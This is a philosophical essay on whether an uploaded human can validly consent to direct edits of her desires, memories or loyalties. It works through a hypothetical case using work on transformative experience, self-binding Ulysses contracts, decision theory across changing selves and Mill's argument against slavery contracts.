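# Consent to having one's own mind edited: advance agreement, self-binding and approval after the change

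## Uploaded people, edits and what consent has to do

Whole brain emulation is the attempt to copy a particular brain into software that works the way the brain did. If this succeeded with a human brain, and the emulation had a mind, the result would be an uploaded person, meaning a human mind continued or copied as running software. That person's memories and motives would be data on a machine, and someone with access to the machine could change them directly, without persuading the person of anything. An edit is a direct change of this kind to someone's desires, memories, loyalties or temperament. Asking whether the person agreed is the natural way to tell edits that resemble medicine from those that resemble assault, but an edit can change the attitudes that lead a person to agree or object.

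### What an emulation is, and how far off

The basic idea of brain emulation is to scan one brain's structure in detail, then build a software model with essentially the same internal causes and effects (Sandberg 2014, *Ethics of brain emulations*, quoted in Chomanski 2022, *Sims and Vulnerability*). This requires more than imitation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory trace itself or report that there was none. Someone editing the emulation's memories would have to find and remove that trace.

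No one has uploaded a human being. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show single synapses, the junctions between neurons, measures about one cubic millimetre, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. In May 2026, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* put human emulation a few decades away and full emulation of zebrafish and fruit fly brains three to eight years away. In a 2024 survey reported in *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), neuroscientists gave a median date of about 2125 for human emulation, though fewer than one in eight of those invited replied. When videos of simulated flies playing computer games spread in September 2026, the neuroscience writer Patrick Mineault responded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies".

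Consent matters here only if an emulation would be someone. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 specialists for *Futures with Digital Minds*. Most thought that a computer system could in principle have experiences (the median probability was 90%), and as a group they rated brain simulations the most likely kind of system to have them. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably leans towards people who already take the idea seriously. But Eric Mandelbaum, whose objections Chomanski reports, argues that consciousness may depend on the particular hardware of neurons, in which case a copy of the brain's wiring might feel nothing. Whether an upload would be the same person as the one who was scanned is a separate dispute. It divided even the 22 practitioners of long-term body and brain preservation whom McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) questioned for *Practitioner forecasts of technological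 progress in biostasis*.

### Why an uploaded person is exposed

It is hard to change a human adult's character against their will. Persuasion takes time and the target can walk away, while drugs are imprecise and wear off. These limits would not protect an uploaded person. Their mental states, Sandberg wrote, "can be erased or changed by anybody with access to the system" that runs them. He added that they might not control the hardware they need to survive, and that someone could copy them without their knowledge. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, whom Chomanski also quotes, speak of the "godlike powers" of whoever runs a simulated world, who could adjust an inhabitant's psychological settings one by one or change the past by returning to a save point.

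Chomanski defines this exposure using an account of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One party is vulnerable to another when they lack something they need to flourish and can get it only from the other party, who is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats each condition as a matter of degree. Vulnerability falls as the number of independent suppliers grows, as the thing supplied becomes less vital, and as rules narrow the supplier's discretion. An uploaded person whom a single firm runs on its own servers is highly vulnerable on all three counts, since the firm supplies the person's continued existence.

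Adults do, of course, make themselves vulnerable all the time, to friends, lovers and airline pilots. Chomanski replies that we do not usually need our friends in order to stay alive, and that the passenger on a plane chose to board. The dependence is unobjectionable partly because the passenger consented to it. Someone who builds an emulation, by contrast, imposes the dependence on a being who could not accept or refuse it beforehand. (That reply is weaker where a living adult asks to be uploaded and the upload is that same adult.)

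Chomanski argues that having great power over another mind need not be wrong in itself. He imagines an undetectable implant that lets one other person, at the press of a button, rewrite the bearer's personality, intelligence and moods, or kill them. A genie offers to bring a frozen embryo to life on condition that it carries the implant. Accepting the offer would plainly be wrong in a world of selfish and cruel people, but Chomanski thinks it permissible in a world where everyone can be relied on to act justly. Since the implant is the same in both worlds, whether accepting is permissible depends on how the holder of the button can be expected to behave and what constrains them. Chomanski proposes institutions as the remedy, and prefers several competing ones to a single central authority. A consent requirement is a more familiar constraint, which forbids the holder to press the button until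 the person with the implant agrees.

### Ana's three edits

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) discuss such edits in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a long list of tentative claims about how humans and digital minds might live together. The possible benefits they list include making firmer promises and getting rid of unwanted addictions, while the dangers include pressure to adopt extreme loyalties.

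Suppose that Ana is an uploaded person and that a firm owns the servers on which she runs. She is considering three edits.

- Edit A would remove a craving that she disowns. She has it, she acts on it, and she wishes she did not.
- Edit B would delete her memory of a bereavement.
- Edit C would install loyalty to the firm that runs her.

Edit A serves values Ana already holds. Edit B removes something she knows, and it may change what she cares about as a side effect, because grief is closely connected to attachment. The sole purpose of edit C is to give her a new value.

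### What consent does

Consent changes what other people may do. A surgeon who cuts a patient open commits an assault unless the patient has given permission. Permission removes the complaint that the surgeon acted without it, but it does not oblige the surgeon to operate or show that the operation is wise. That complaint can stand even where the act did good. If the firm deleted Ana's craving overnight without asking her, she might wake up better off and still have been wronged.

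A bare "yes" is not always valid consent. Law and medical ethics usually set four conditions. The person must have decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate the particular decision. They must have adequate information about what will happen, the possible consequences and the alternatives. They must choose voluntarily, free of coercion and manipulation. And they must be able to withdraw. These conditions developed around treatments that leave the patient's values mostly unchanged, and each is harder to apply when the edit is to the values themselves.

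People weigh a decision with the values they have, which makes capacity hard to assess when the decision would change those values. If Ana were choosing a knee operation, she would judge the result by the same standards that led her to choose it. But she would weigh the offer of edit C as someone who prizes her independence, and after the edit she would weigh the same offer as someone devoted to the firm. Tests of capacity generally check whether a patient can follow the facts and reason with them, without grading the patient's values. Ana would pass such a test both before and after edit C, so it would not detect the change that matters most, which is the change in her values. With edit A, the problem arises before the edit, since the craving may distort her thinking about whether to be rid of it. An uploaded person also faces a risk with no close parallel in a hospital, because the operator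 controls her mental state when she hears the question. An hour of artificially raised confidence might be enough to get a signature from someone who is lucid by every ordinary measure.

People asked to consent to an edit would lack information for a technical reason as well as a philosophical one. To run a brain in software, engineers would have to copy it faithfully, but to edit it safely they would also have to know which parts of the copy carry which attitudes. Zanichelli and colleagues describe inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem. In the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 70.5% of neuroscientists agreed that long-term memories rest mainly on connections between neurons and the strength of those connections, but there was no consensus on which physical features, or what level of detail, are critical. Laboratory experiments have already erased selected memories,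 so edit B has some experimental basis. But firms could well become able to alter uploaded minds before they can predict the effects, and they would then be unable to disclose all the side effects when asking for consent.

Even if the engineers could predict everything, Ana would still have to judge a way of caring that she has never had. Bostrom and Shulman allow for this when they warn of users who fail to foresee the drawbacks of a change in motivation, "practical or philosophical". With Edit B, Ana knows before the deletion exactly what she would lose. Afterwards she can learn what she agreed to only if someone tells her about the death, which would undo part of the edit.

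Voluntariness looks weakest in edit C, where the party that proposes the edit also keeps Ana running. Bostrom and Shulman list employers among those who might press for such changes, along with religious authorities, political movements, friends and family. The firm can put pressure on Ana without threatening her, because she knows it pays for the servers and she may see colleagues who accepted the edit get faster hardware or longer contracts. An operator willing to cheat could ask Ana, and if she refused, restore her to her state of that morning and ask again in different words until she agreed. She would remember only the last conversation, in which she freely said yes. Bostrom and Shulman want stronger standards of informed consent for a world in which such things are possible. They also doubt that informed consent reliably protects digital minds, even ones as capable as a human adult,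 partly because consent can be engineered.

A person can withdraw consent after an edit only if the edit can be reversed and she might want to reverse it. A saved state, meaning a stored snapshot of Ana from before the edit, could perhaps make reversal possible, but she may not be willing to use it. Bostrom and Shulman point out that new motives can be "self-protective". A loyal Ana would regard the removal of her loyalty as a betrayal and refuse it. Not wanting an edit reversed doesn't by itself make the edit suspect, since after edit A, Ana won't want her craving back either, just as she hoped. The cases differ because she rejected the craving before the edit, whereas her objection to losing the loyalty would come from the edit that made her loyal.

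### Before, between and after

Ana might authorize an edit at one time and refuse it at another. Suppose she signs for the edit on Monday and the firm schedules it for Friday.

Ana's signature on Monday is prior consent, which is permission that a person gives before their own mind is edited. Its great advantage is that no edit has yet changed the attitudes behind it. Its weakness is that Ana is deciding for a later self who, after the edit, may not share her reasons for signing.

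On Wednesday she changes her mind. In ordinary medicine, her refusal would cancel the earlier permission. But with edit A, she may have told the firm on Monday that the craving would make her change her mind by midweek, and that it should go ahead regardless. This is a Ulysses contract, an agreement in which a person authorizes others to hold them to a present decision and ignore their own later objection. It is named after the hero who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. To act on it, the firm would have to edit a woman who is telling it to stop. Ana made both statements before any edit, so the dispute is about which of them has authority. The same clause looks far worse for edit C, because Wednesday's refusal may be the last opinion of the firm that Ana forms for herself. The firm could also leave her no time to change her mind, by pausing her as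 soon as she signs and making the edit while she is not running. Anaesthesia prevents a patient's second thoughts in a similar way, but the patient expects it.

By Saturday the edited Ana can say that she is glad. This is post-edit approval, and it draws on experience of living with the result, which Monday's Ana did not have. It comes too late to be permission. A surgeon who operates without asking has already done wrong by the time the patient says thank you, although the thanks may count as forgiveness or as evidence that the operation was a good one. The strength of that evidence depends on the edit. After edit A, Ana's gladness agrees with what she wanted all along. After edit B, she can report that she feels lighter, but she can no longer compare that relief with what she gave up for it. After edit C, her gladness is hard to separate from the loyalty that the firm installed.

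## Agreeing in advance to a change in one's own values

Suppose that on Monday Ana signs an agreement to have her values edited, and on Saturday she wakes up with them changed. She is lucid, nobody has interfered with her mood, and the firm has told her everything it knows about the edit. She never wavers or objects, so nobody has to override a refusal, as they would under a Ulysses contract. If prior consent can ever authorize a change of values, it should do so here.

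In *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, Jacobs (2023) explains that informed consent in medicine both authorizes treatment and helps patients choose what suits their values. If a woman who longs for children accepts a drug without knowing that it will probably make her sterile, she has signed the form, but the consent process hasn't helped her choose according to her values. Similarly, Ana's signature might authorize the edit even if she has no way to judge whether it suits her.

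### What Ana cannot find out beforehand

L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot evaluate certain experiences before having them. One of her examples is an offer to become a vampire. No human knows what being a vampire is like, and the change would also alter what the person cares about. A vegan who loves sunbathing would come to find both the diet and the sun repugnant. Paul's everyday example is having a first child. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, quotes her definitions of two kinds of transformation. An epistemic transformation is one in which someone learns something they could not have learned without the experience, while a personal transformation changes their point of view enough to revise their core preferences.

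Paul challenges a familiar picture of rational decision, in which a person imagines how each option would turn out, values each possible result, weighs it by its likelihood, and picks the option with the best score. Someone who faces an epistemic transformation cannot do this, because they can't imagine the result well enough to value it. Personal transformation adds a separate difficulty. Even someone who could imagine life as a parent perfectly clearly would still have to settle whether to judge that life by their current preferences or by the ones they would have as a parent.

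This argument applies more strongly to some of Ana's three edits than to others. She may well remember life before the craving, and if so, edit A would return her to something she knows. She also remembers life before her bereavement, but edit B wouldn't return her to it, because the person would still be dead, she wouldn't know it, and her friends would avoid the subject. Edit C is designed to be a personal transformation. Ana has perhaps been loyal to a friend or a cause and can extrapolate a little from that, but edit C would make her devoted to something she now regards as a supplier of servers.

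In *Transformative Choices*, Ruth Chang distinguishes choices that lead to a transforming event from choices that transform a person simply by being made. Chang argues that Paul's cases, which are of the first kind, raise no difficulty for standard theories of rational choice. This is plausible when the only problem is ignorance. A diner who has never tasted durian can still estimate the odds of liking it, and Ana could do the same for her life after edit A. But edit C would change what she likes, so estimating the odds that she would like the result doesn't settle whether her preferences before or after the edit should count.

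Someone considering an edit could ask people who have already had it, but Paul is wary of relying on such reports for choices about who to become. In her view, someone who doesn't want children but has one because surveys find parents more satisfied has let experts make the decision. The surveys may also mislead. In *Transformative Treatments*, Paul and Healy examine randomized experiments, which compare treated people with similar untreated people. They argue that when the treatment radically changes those who receive it, the two groups no longer match, and the measured difference between them does not reveal the mismatch.

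Suppose the firm recruits two hundred volunteers, gives edit C to a hundred of them at random, and a year later asks everyone to rate their lives out of ten. The edited group averages 8 and the others average 5. Loyalty may have improved the volunteers' lives, perhaps by giving them a sense of purpose. It may also have changed what they count as a good life, so that the same working week now gets a higher rating. The experiment would show that the edit raised the ratings, but not which of these happened, and Ana needs to know that before she signs.

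### Patients who agree to a change of outlook

Some psychiatric patients already face a milder form of Ana's choice. Psychedelic-assisted therapy combines psychotherapy with a drug such as psilocybin, and researchers have repeatedly recorded shifts in values, personality and beliefs after people take these drugs. Jacobs applies Paul's argument to these patients, who can't know what the drug session will be like or how they will see things once it has changed them. He concludes that thorough disclosure may be enough for patients to authorize the treatment, but cannot enable them to choose it in line with their values. *Ethical issues with psychedelic-assisted treatments in psychiatry*, a systematic review from September 2025, also lists the unpredictability of long-term changes in belief among the obstacles to disclosure.

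Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, defends informed consent to psychedelic therapy while granting Jacobs's demanding standard for the sake of argument. Other defenders had pointed out that people validly agree to marry, move house or start a job without being able to imagine the results in full. Villiger finds these comparisons inadequate because a relationship changes people gradually, so they can reconsider along the way, and they can leave a job or a city they dislike. A single psychedelic session may change someone's outlook immediately and permanently.

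Villiger's own reply starts from the fact that patients know how bad their present life is. Paul had described a saxophonist, blind from birth, considering an operation to give him sight. His music and sense of identity have grown out of his blindness, so the operation threatens things he treasures. A severely depressed patient, by contrast, wants to be rid of the outlook that the illness has imposed. Villiger borrows an argument from Rachel McKinnon's work on gender transition. If staying the same almost certainly means misery, and changing offers a real chance of happiness, then changing can be the rational choice even for someone who cannot picture the life that would follow.

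The chance of benefit still has to outweigh the risk of ending up worse off, which Villiger assesses using other researchers' published results. One meta-analysis found that 57% of patients responded to psychedelic therapy and 45% went into remission. Negative symptoms followed the session in 0.9% of 250 participants at Johns Hopkins University and 0.9% of 110 participants at a Swiss laboratory. A review of 43 studies found no serious long-term harm directly attributable to the drugs. Villiger calls the figures preliminary. They come from small, closely supervised trials that excluded people with psychotic or bipolar disorders, and he limits his conclusion to similar patients and settings.

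I would be wrong to read these numbers as measuring whether the changes of value were good ones.

Trials count relief from symptoms as a benefit and medical injury as a harm, so a patient who recovered from depression but lost interest in her marriage would be recorded as a success. In follow-ups 6 to 14 months later, an average of 76% of participants ranked the session among the most meaningful experiences of their lives. They judged it by the values they held afterward, which the session itself may have changed. Paul and Healy describe this difficulty.

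Villiger's defence also depends on how bad the affliction is. It fits edit A if the craving makes Ana wretched, but much less well if the craving is a nuisance. In one set of interviews, many patients who had taken psychedelics to stop smoking later put giving up cigarettes among the least important results. Villiger infers that smoking had not made their lives especially bad, and that they had poorly understood what the treatment would mean for them. Edit C relieves no affliction, so Ana would be in the same position as the saxophonist. The first uploaded people to consider any edit would also have no trial results to consult.

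### Mistakes that nobody would want to correct

When a drug has an unexpected effect, the patient usually complains and the doctor changes the prescription. But a harmful edit to someone's motives may produce no complaint. Suppose engineers remove Ana's craving and accidentally remove most of her ambition too. Afterwards, she doesn't miss her ambition, because missing it would take some of the ambition she has lost. She reports that the edit went well, so the engineers repeat it on the next customer.

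Self-protective motives can thus preserve an engineer's mistake as well as an intended change. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific, permanent choices early on, especially changes that could accidentally remove the desire to undo them. They also suggest restricting certain kinds of mental modification, so they apparently don't expect stricter informed consent alone to solve the problem. The firm could still disclose more than a hospital does, by listing the possible side effects and telling Ana which of them she would no longer mind after the change.

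### Weighing two sets of values

Even with perfect information, Ana would have to decide how much her later self's preferences should count. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) proposes that she decide as if her selves at different times were a group making the decision together. Each self gives each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly it values that outcome. Ana assigns the selves weights that add up to 1 and chooses the option with the highest weighted average utility. If she is unsure what an option will lead to, she also multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by how probable she now thinks it is.

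Suppose that Monday's Ana values being edited at −10 and that the edited Ana would value it at +20. If no edit takes place, both Monday's Ana and the unedited Ana of the following Saturday value that outcome at 0. Let *w* be the weight of the later self, which leaves 1 − *w* for the earlier one. The edit then scores

(1 − *w*) × (−10) + *w* × 20 = 30*w* − 10.

This is greater than 0 only if *w* is greater than 1/3. With equal weights the edit scores +5, so Ana should accept it even though she now dislikes it. Pettigrew's own example has the same form. A woman would be frustrated as a police officer by her present values, but contented by the values police work would give her. She should join the police if her present self's weight is below 5/7.

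Suppose a more intense edit makes the edited Ana value it at +200, while Monday's Ana dislikes it as much as before. The score becomes 210*w* − 10, and the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 0.05. In general, if the earlier self loses *c* and the later self gains *b*, the later self needs a weight above *c*/(*c* + *b*), which approaches zero as *b* grows. Whoever designs the edit can set *b*, and so could make it large enough for the edit to be approved.

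Ana has a defence under Pettigrew's formula, because it allows the weights to differ between possible futures. If she gave a fanatically loyal later self a weight of 0.02, the edit would score −5.8 despite the +200. But she would need a reason for so low a weight. She might say that the loyal self shares too little with her, or that the firm produced its enthusiasm. Either reason may be a good one, but the outcome would then depend on that reason rather than on the averaging.

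Averaging −10 and +20 makes sense only if they are on the same scale, and they may not be. The zero and unit of a utility scale are conventions, as with temperature, so averaging the utilities of two selves without a common scale would be like averaging Celsius with Fahrenheit. The zero matters as much as the unit. If the zero of the edited Ana's scale is moved up by 30 points, her +20 becomes −10, and the edit loses whatever the weights.

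One proposed solution is to give every self's worst outcome a 0 and its best outcome a 1. This would limit inflated enthusiasm, since no self could value anything at 200. Pettigrew rejects it because a man who imagined ever more horrible tortures would lower the bottom of his scale, and the value of lemon ice cream would rise for him just because he had imagined them. Another solution, from the economist John Harsanyi, is for the chooser to imagine being each self in turn and say which position she would prefer. But Paul thinks it is impossible to imagine being a transformed self.

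Pettigrew's alternative needs only comparisons of differences. The edited Ana might judge that her liking for the firm's work has grown by exactly the amount by which she used to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Two suitable judgements of this kind fix both the zero and the unit. Someone whose values drifted over years, and who remembers the drift, can make them fairly easily. They are harder for an uploaded person, because an edit can alter her memory of how strongly she once wanted things, and because Monday's Ana needs the numbers before the edited Ana exists. She can make rough comparisons, but a threshold of 0.05 implies more precision than anyone in her position has.

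Pettigrew's rule concerns what it is rational for Ana to choose, so a favourable score would not give the firm permission either. If she calculates a score of +5 and still declines, she may be making a mistake, but the firm has no more right to edit her than before.

### When the firm also pays for the servers

The party that wants edit C also pays for Ana's running time, and her agreement might be valid by the standards of commerce but not by those of medicine. Jacobs notes that two supermarkets control about 70% of the Australian grocery market. A supplier who cuts its prices because one of them threatens to drop it has not agreed entirely voluntarily, but the contract is still valid. Medicine sets a higher standard because patients waive more important rights and know much less than their doctors. Both reasons apply to Ana. A supplier with a bad contract can also keep resenting it and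 look for another buyer next year, whereas edit C would remove Ana's wish to look for an alternative.

Whether Ana's consent is valid depends largely on what happens if she refuses. Suppose she has already paid for ten more years of running time, and the firm tells her to accept the edit or be switched off. The firm is threatening to take away something she is entitled to, so her agreement doesn't authorize the edit. Suppose instead that her contract ends in December, the firm owes her nothing afterwards, and it offers her another decade in exchange for her loyalty. This looks more like an offer, since it gives her an additional option. Forbidding it might leave her with no running time after December.

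In the second case, Ana's life may end if she refuses. People can make valid decisions under that kind of pressure, as when a patient agrees to an amputation to stop an infection. But the surgeon did not cause the infection and has no use for the leg, whereas the firm gains from the edit and may have chosen the contract's end date. The cleanest remedy is to separate the two transactions by securing Ana's running time, preferably from another supplier, before anyone asks her about loyalty. If she still agrees, her answer is evidence about edit C, whereas without that security it may show only that she wants to go on living.

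Ana's answer would affect other people too. Bostrom and Shulman worry that an unusually compliant digital mind could copy itself to meet demand for compliant minds, creating an enormous exploited underclass. If one of Ana's colleagues is happy to take edit C, a thousand loyal copies of him could compete for her job. That competition would make it very hard for her to refuse the edit, even though each copy might have consented without any pressure.

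### Agreeing to lose the power to withdraw

Ana can withdraw until the firm pauses her for the edit, but she cannot object while she is paused. Judges have disagreed about whether consent can outlast the ability to withdraw it. In *R v J.A.*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in May 2011, a woman had agreed to erotic asphyxiation, and her partner continued the sexual activity after she lost consciousness. *Top court rules unconscious person cannot consent to sex*, in Canadian Lawyer, reported that the court restored his conviction for sexual assault by six votes to three. Chief Justice McLachlin wrote for the majority that the law requires active consent throughout, which an unconscious person cannot give even if she agreed beforehand.

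The majority reasoned that people must be able to ask a partner to stop at any point, and that counting the woman as consenting would take away her right to change her mind. According to Xtra Magazine's *Supreme Court rules in advance-consent-to-sex case*, the three dissenting judges answered that she had consented while conscious. In their view, her decision about what should happen while she was unconscious deserved respect.

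The ruling interprets Canada's law of sexual assault, and surgeons still operate on anaesthetized patients who agreed beforehand, so the pause by itself need not invalidate Ana's consent. Edit C differs from both the operation and the Canadian case because Ana would wake with her judgement of the firm already changed. A surgical patient wakes with the same judgement she had when she signed, and can complain if she finds that the surgeon went too far.

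The firm could restore some of her power to withdraw by making the edit in ten small steps and asking her after each one whether to continue. She would then have a chance to reconsider, as Villiger finds people do in gradual transformations. Asking would really protect her with edit A, because her reasons for wanting to lose the craving don't depend on the steps already taken. With edit C, the protection would weaken with each step. By the seventh, the person deciding whether to continue would already be fairly devoted to the firm.

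John Stuart Mill considered a permanent loss of this power in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought society should generally leave adults to run their own lives, but that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should be void. He argued that the reason for respecting a person's choices is his liberty. Freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free", Mill wrote, and by selling himself a person gives up all future use of his liberty in a single act.

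Mill's argument is harder to apply to Ana than to the slave. The slave may want to leave and be unable to, whereas Ana, after edit C, may be legally free to leave but never want to. A defender of the edit could say that she has kept her liberty and uses it to stay, as a contented employee does. People also make valid decisions they will later not want to reverse. Many parents would not go back to being childless, and Ana hopes never to want her craving back. A rule against consenting to any change that removes the wish to undo it would forbid edit A, and perhaps parenthood.

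A narrower rule fits Mill's reasoning better. It would make consent void when it gives another party lasting power over a person and also removes her ability to judge how that party uses it. Edits A and B give nobody such power. Edit C gives it to the firm, which could worsen Ana's conditions year after year without her objecting. Mill accepted that ordinary life requires people to agree to some limits on their freedom, and he cited Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that contracts for personal service should bind only for a limited time. Edit C could also be temporary, if the engineers could make the loyalty fade after a year. Ana would then decide whether to renew it, with roughly the judgement she had when she first signed and the memory of a year devoted to the firm.

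## Ulysses contracts and the authority of the earlier self

Ana's agreement is harder to defend if she wavers. Under her Ulysses contract for edit A, the firm would remove the craving even if she asked on Wednesday to cancel. That clause is justified only if her Monday self has authority over the edit that her Wednesday self lacks.

### How the contract works

In her contract, Ana instructs an engineer on Monday to remove the craving. She specifies a triggering condition: the craving has returned and she is asking to cancel. On Wednesday the craving returns and she asks to cancel. The engineer confirms that the condition holds, disregards her objection and makes the edit.

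Most advance directives help carry out a person's future wishes, but Bell points out in *Thwarting the diseased will* that a Ulysses contract is designed to frustrate them. The person who carries it out therefore has to act against the wishes of someone who is talking to him. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Unlike Homer's crew, who had wax in their ears, Ana's engineer will hear everything she says. The crew also untied Ulysses once the ship had passed the Sirens, and he sailed on with his values unchanged, while Ana's edit could last as long as she runs.

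The social theorist Jon Elster made the episode a standard example in his book *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). The economist Thomas Schelling, who acknowledged a debt to Elster, asked what the helper ought to do in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982). He first distinguished the problem from ordinary changes of taste. A traveller who expects to want the late film may book a hotel room with a television to provide for that later preference. Another traveller, who expects to want the film just as much, may ask for a room without a television to stop herself from watching it.

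Schelling's main example is Captain Ahab in an early film of *Moby Dick*. Three sailors hold Ahab down while the blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to close the wound. Ahab knows what will happen if they leave the wound alone, and he clearly begs them to stop. Schelling at first thought the case was easy, since he was sure that in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors afterwards. Then he noticed that he was being brave about pain he did not face himself. He concluded that he could not work out whether the life was worth the pain, and that he was just taking the side of the Ahab who wanted to live. Monday's Ana is in a similar position, because she isn't craving anything when she decides how much Wednesday's craving should count.

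### When the two selves disagree only about timing

Economists have a simple model of why someone would want to bind herself. Suppose Ana can have a reward worth 10 tomorrow or one worth 15 the day after, and she counts any future reward at half its value, however far off it is.

| | Reward of 10 | Reward of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Valued today | 10 × ½ = 5 | 15 × ½ = 7.5 |
| Valued tomorrow | 10 | 15 × ½ = 7.5 |

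Today Ana prefers to wait for the 15. Tomorrow the 10 will be available immediately and count in full, so she will take it. Her preference reverses because of the sharp drop in value between now and later, which economists call present bias. If she instead halved a reward again for each further day of delay, today's values would be 5 and 3.75 and tomorrow's would be 10 and 7.5. She would be impatient but consistent, preferring the 10 on both days.

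She will pay for a contract if she foresees the reversal, and otherwise she will see no need for one. Today she values waiting at 7.5 and expects to take the early reward, which she values at 5, so she would pay up to 2.5 now to have someone hold her to the plan. A fine of 3 for taking the early reward would also work, because tomorrow that reward would be worth 7 to her after the fine, and waiting would be worth 7.5. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) proves that someone who expects self-control problems may pay to make her own range of payoffs strictly worse, which someone who trusts her future self would never do.

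In this example both selves have the same values. If the same two rewards were a year away, Ana would choose the 15 whether she decided today or tomorrow. Without her present bias, she would choose the 15 in the original case too. The earlier self can therefore appeal to a ranking that the later self accepts for every date except her own. But if an edit has made Ana loyal to the firm, removing her present bias will not make her agree with her earlier self, who prized her independence. The two would disagree as much about a reward a year away as about one today, and the earlier Ana may have no shared value to cite.

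An uploaded person might also be able to have the bias itself edited away, a remedy that the usual model leaves out. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) observes that humans generally can't change their preferences significantly, so they manage them with commitments. If Ana could have her bias removed, she would value the rewards at 10 and 15 on both days and need no one to restrain her. She might still need a Ulysses contract to make sure she went through with the edit.

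Ana's refusal on Wednesday may also be reasonable rather than a lapse. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) distinguishes people who discount the future because they face temptation, and who want commitment if they realize this, from people who discount it because they are uncertain, and who want flexibility. Suppose the firm learns on Tuesday that its last customer lost her ambition along with her craving. Ana would then have good reason to refuse on Wednesday, but under the clause she wrote, the engineer would ignore her. She could exempt refusals based on new facts. The engineer would then have to tell good reasons from pretexts, and people with a strong craving are good at inventing reasons.

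### Why the earlier will might win

One answer appeals to self-government. People run their lives partly by making plans and keeping to them, and someone who knows her own weaknesses may govern herself better with help. This explains why Ana would want the contract, but it does not yet explain why the engineer should side with Monday's Ana, since Wednesday's Ana is also deciding what happens to her own mind.

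Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, offer a reason to prefer the earlier decision. They argue that competence comes in degrees, so a patient may pass the usual test when she refuses treatment and still be less competent than she was when she signed. That could well be true of Ana on Wednesday. But a general rule that the more competent decision wins would be alarming. Most people are sharper on some days than on others, and a threshold for capacity protects their right to refuse on days when they are less sharp but still competent. Standing and Lawlor make their case for people with severe, recurring mental illness who have relapsed before. Their argument would apply to Ana only if her craving had repeatedly overturned her earlier decisions and she had later regretted it.

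In *Protecting autonomy as authenticity using Ulysses contracts* (2005), Van Willigenburg and Delaere argue that these contracts uphold the guidance of a person's "deepest identity conferring concerns" and so protect the possibility of being a self at all. They think this is what we should defend, instead of self-government. Their argument fits edit A well. If Ana's deepest concerns are her work and her friends, and the craving keeps pulling her away from both, the engineer who ignores her on Wednesday is acting for what she cares about most.

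But being earlier does not make a self authentic. Schelling describes a patient who pleads at night to be allowed to die and at midday is relieved that nobody took the plea seriously. The patient's judgement may have been distorted at night, or the memory of the pain may have faded by midday. Schelling thinks both selves can be authentic, in which case the helper has to deal fairly with two people's needs and cannot settle the matter by deciding which one is real. He also reports that Elster proposed identifying the authentic self by a typical difference between the two, which is that one plans ahead and arranges constraints on the other, who attends only to the present episode. Monday's Ana would pass this test and Wednesday's would fail it. After edit C, however, the loyal Ana could plan as carefully as anyone, perhaps by signing contracts to protect her loyalty.

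Some psychiatric proposals avoid the clash between two competent decisions. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, for example, recommends directives that doctors can enforce only after the patient has lost the capacity to decide about treatment. Davis (2008), in *How to Justify Enforcing a Ulysses Contract When Ulysses Is Competent to Refuse*, considers the harder case of a patient who is still competent to refuse treatment. Davis argues that carers should act so that the patient can shape her circumstances as she wishes over time, because she will live with the long-term consequences. They should neither look back to what she once wanted nor give her only what she wants at this moment.

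Suppose a patient is ill for two weeks a year and well for the other fifty. Davis's argument is persuasive here, because treating her against her will during those two weeks may give her the life she wants during the fifty. It is also persuasive for edit A, if Ana resents the craving whenever it has subsided. But it can't settle whether to make edit C, because Davis's standard depends on the agent's wishes over time, and the engineer's choice determines what those wishes will be. Ana will spend the next fifty weeks wanting the life of a loyal employee if the firm makes the edit, and wanting her independence if it doesn't.

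Franklin-Hall (2023), in *Binding the Self*, proposes a condition that handles this better because it ties the earlier decision to the person who now exists. The earlier will has authority only insofar as it expresses the values still attributable to the later self better than her own later statement does. On Wednesday, Ana says she wants to keep the craving. Suppose she still cares about her work and her friends, and still wishes she craved nothing. Monday's instruction then expresses those values better than her refusal does. The engineer could look for evidence of this on Wednesday by asking about her life in general, since his claim is about what she values now.

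The condition also limits what Ana can do to her successors. If she spent ten years coming to enjoy what she once called a craving, an old instruction to remove it would lapse because it no longer expressed her values. Now suppose an intruder installs loyalty to the firm. Monday's Ana can still speak for her love of independence if it survives underneath, but not if the intruder erases it. Awkwardly, this means more thorough interference weakens her earlier will further. The installed loyalty may not be attributable to Ana either, but that would only disqualify her later statement. It wouldn't restore the erased value, so the earlier instruction would still need some other support.

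In *Ulysses revisited*, Hallich (2024) denies that the earlier will should be binding. He considers patients who authorize compulsory treatment for periods when their competence is temporarily reduced. In his view, the contract justifies the physician in treating them and protects the physician from blame, but whether the treatment was right depends on whether the patient consents to it in retrospect. A physician who justifiably follows the contract may therefore turn out to have acted wrongly, and ignoring it may turn out to have been right.

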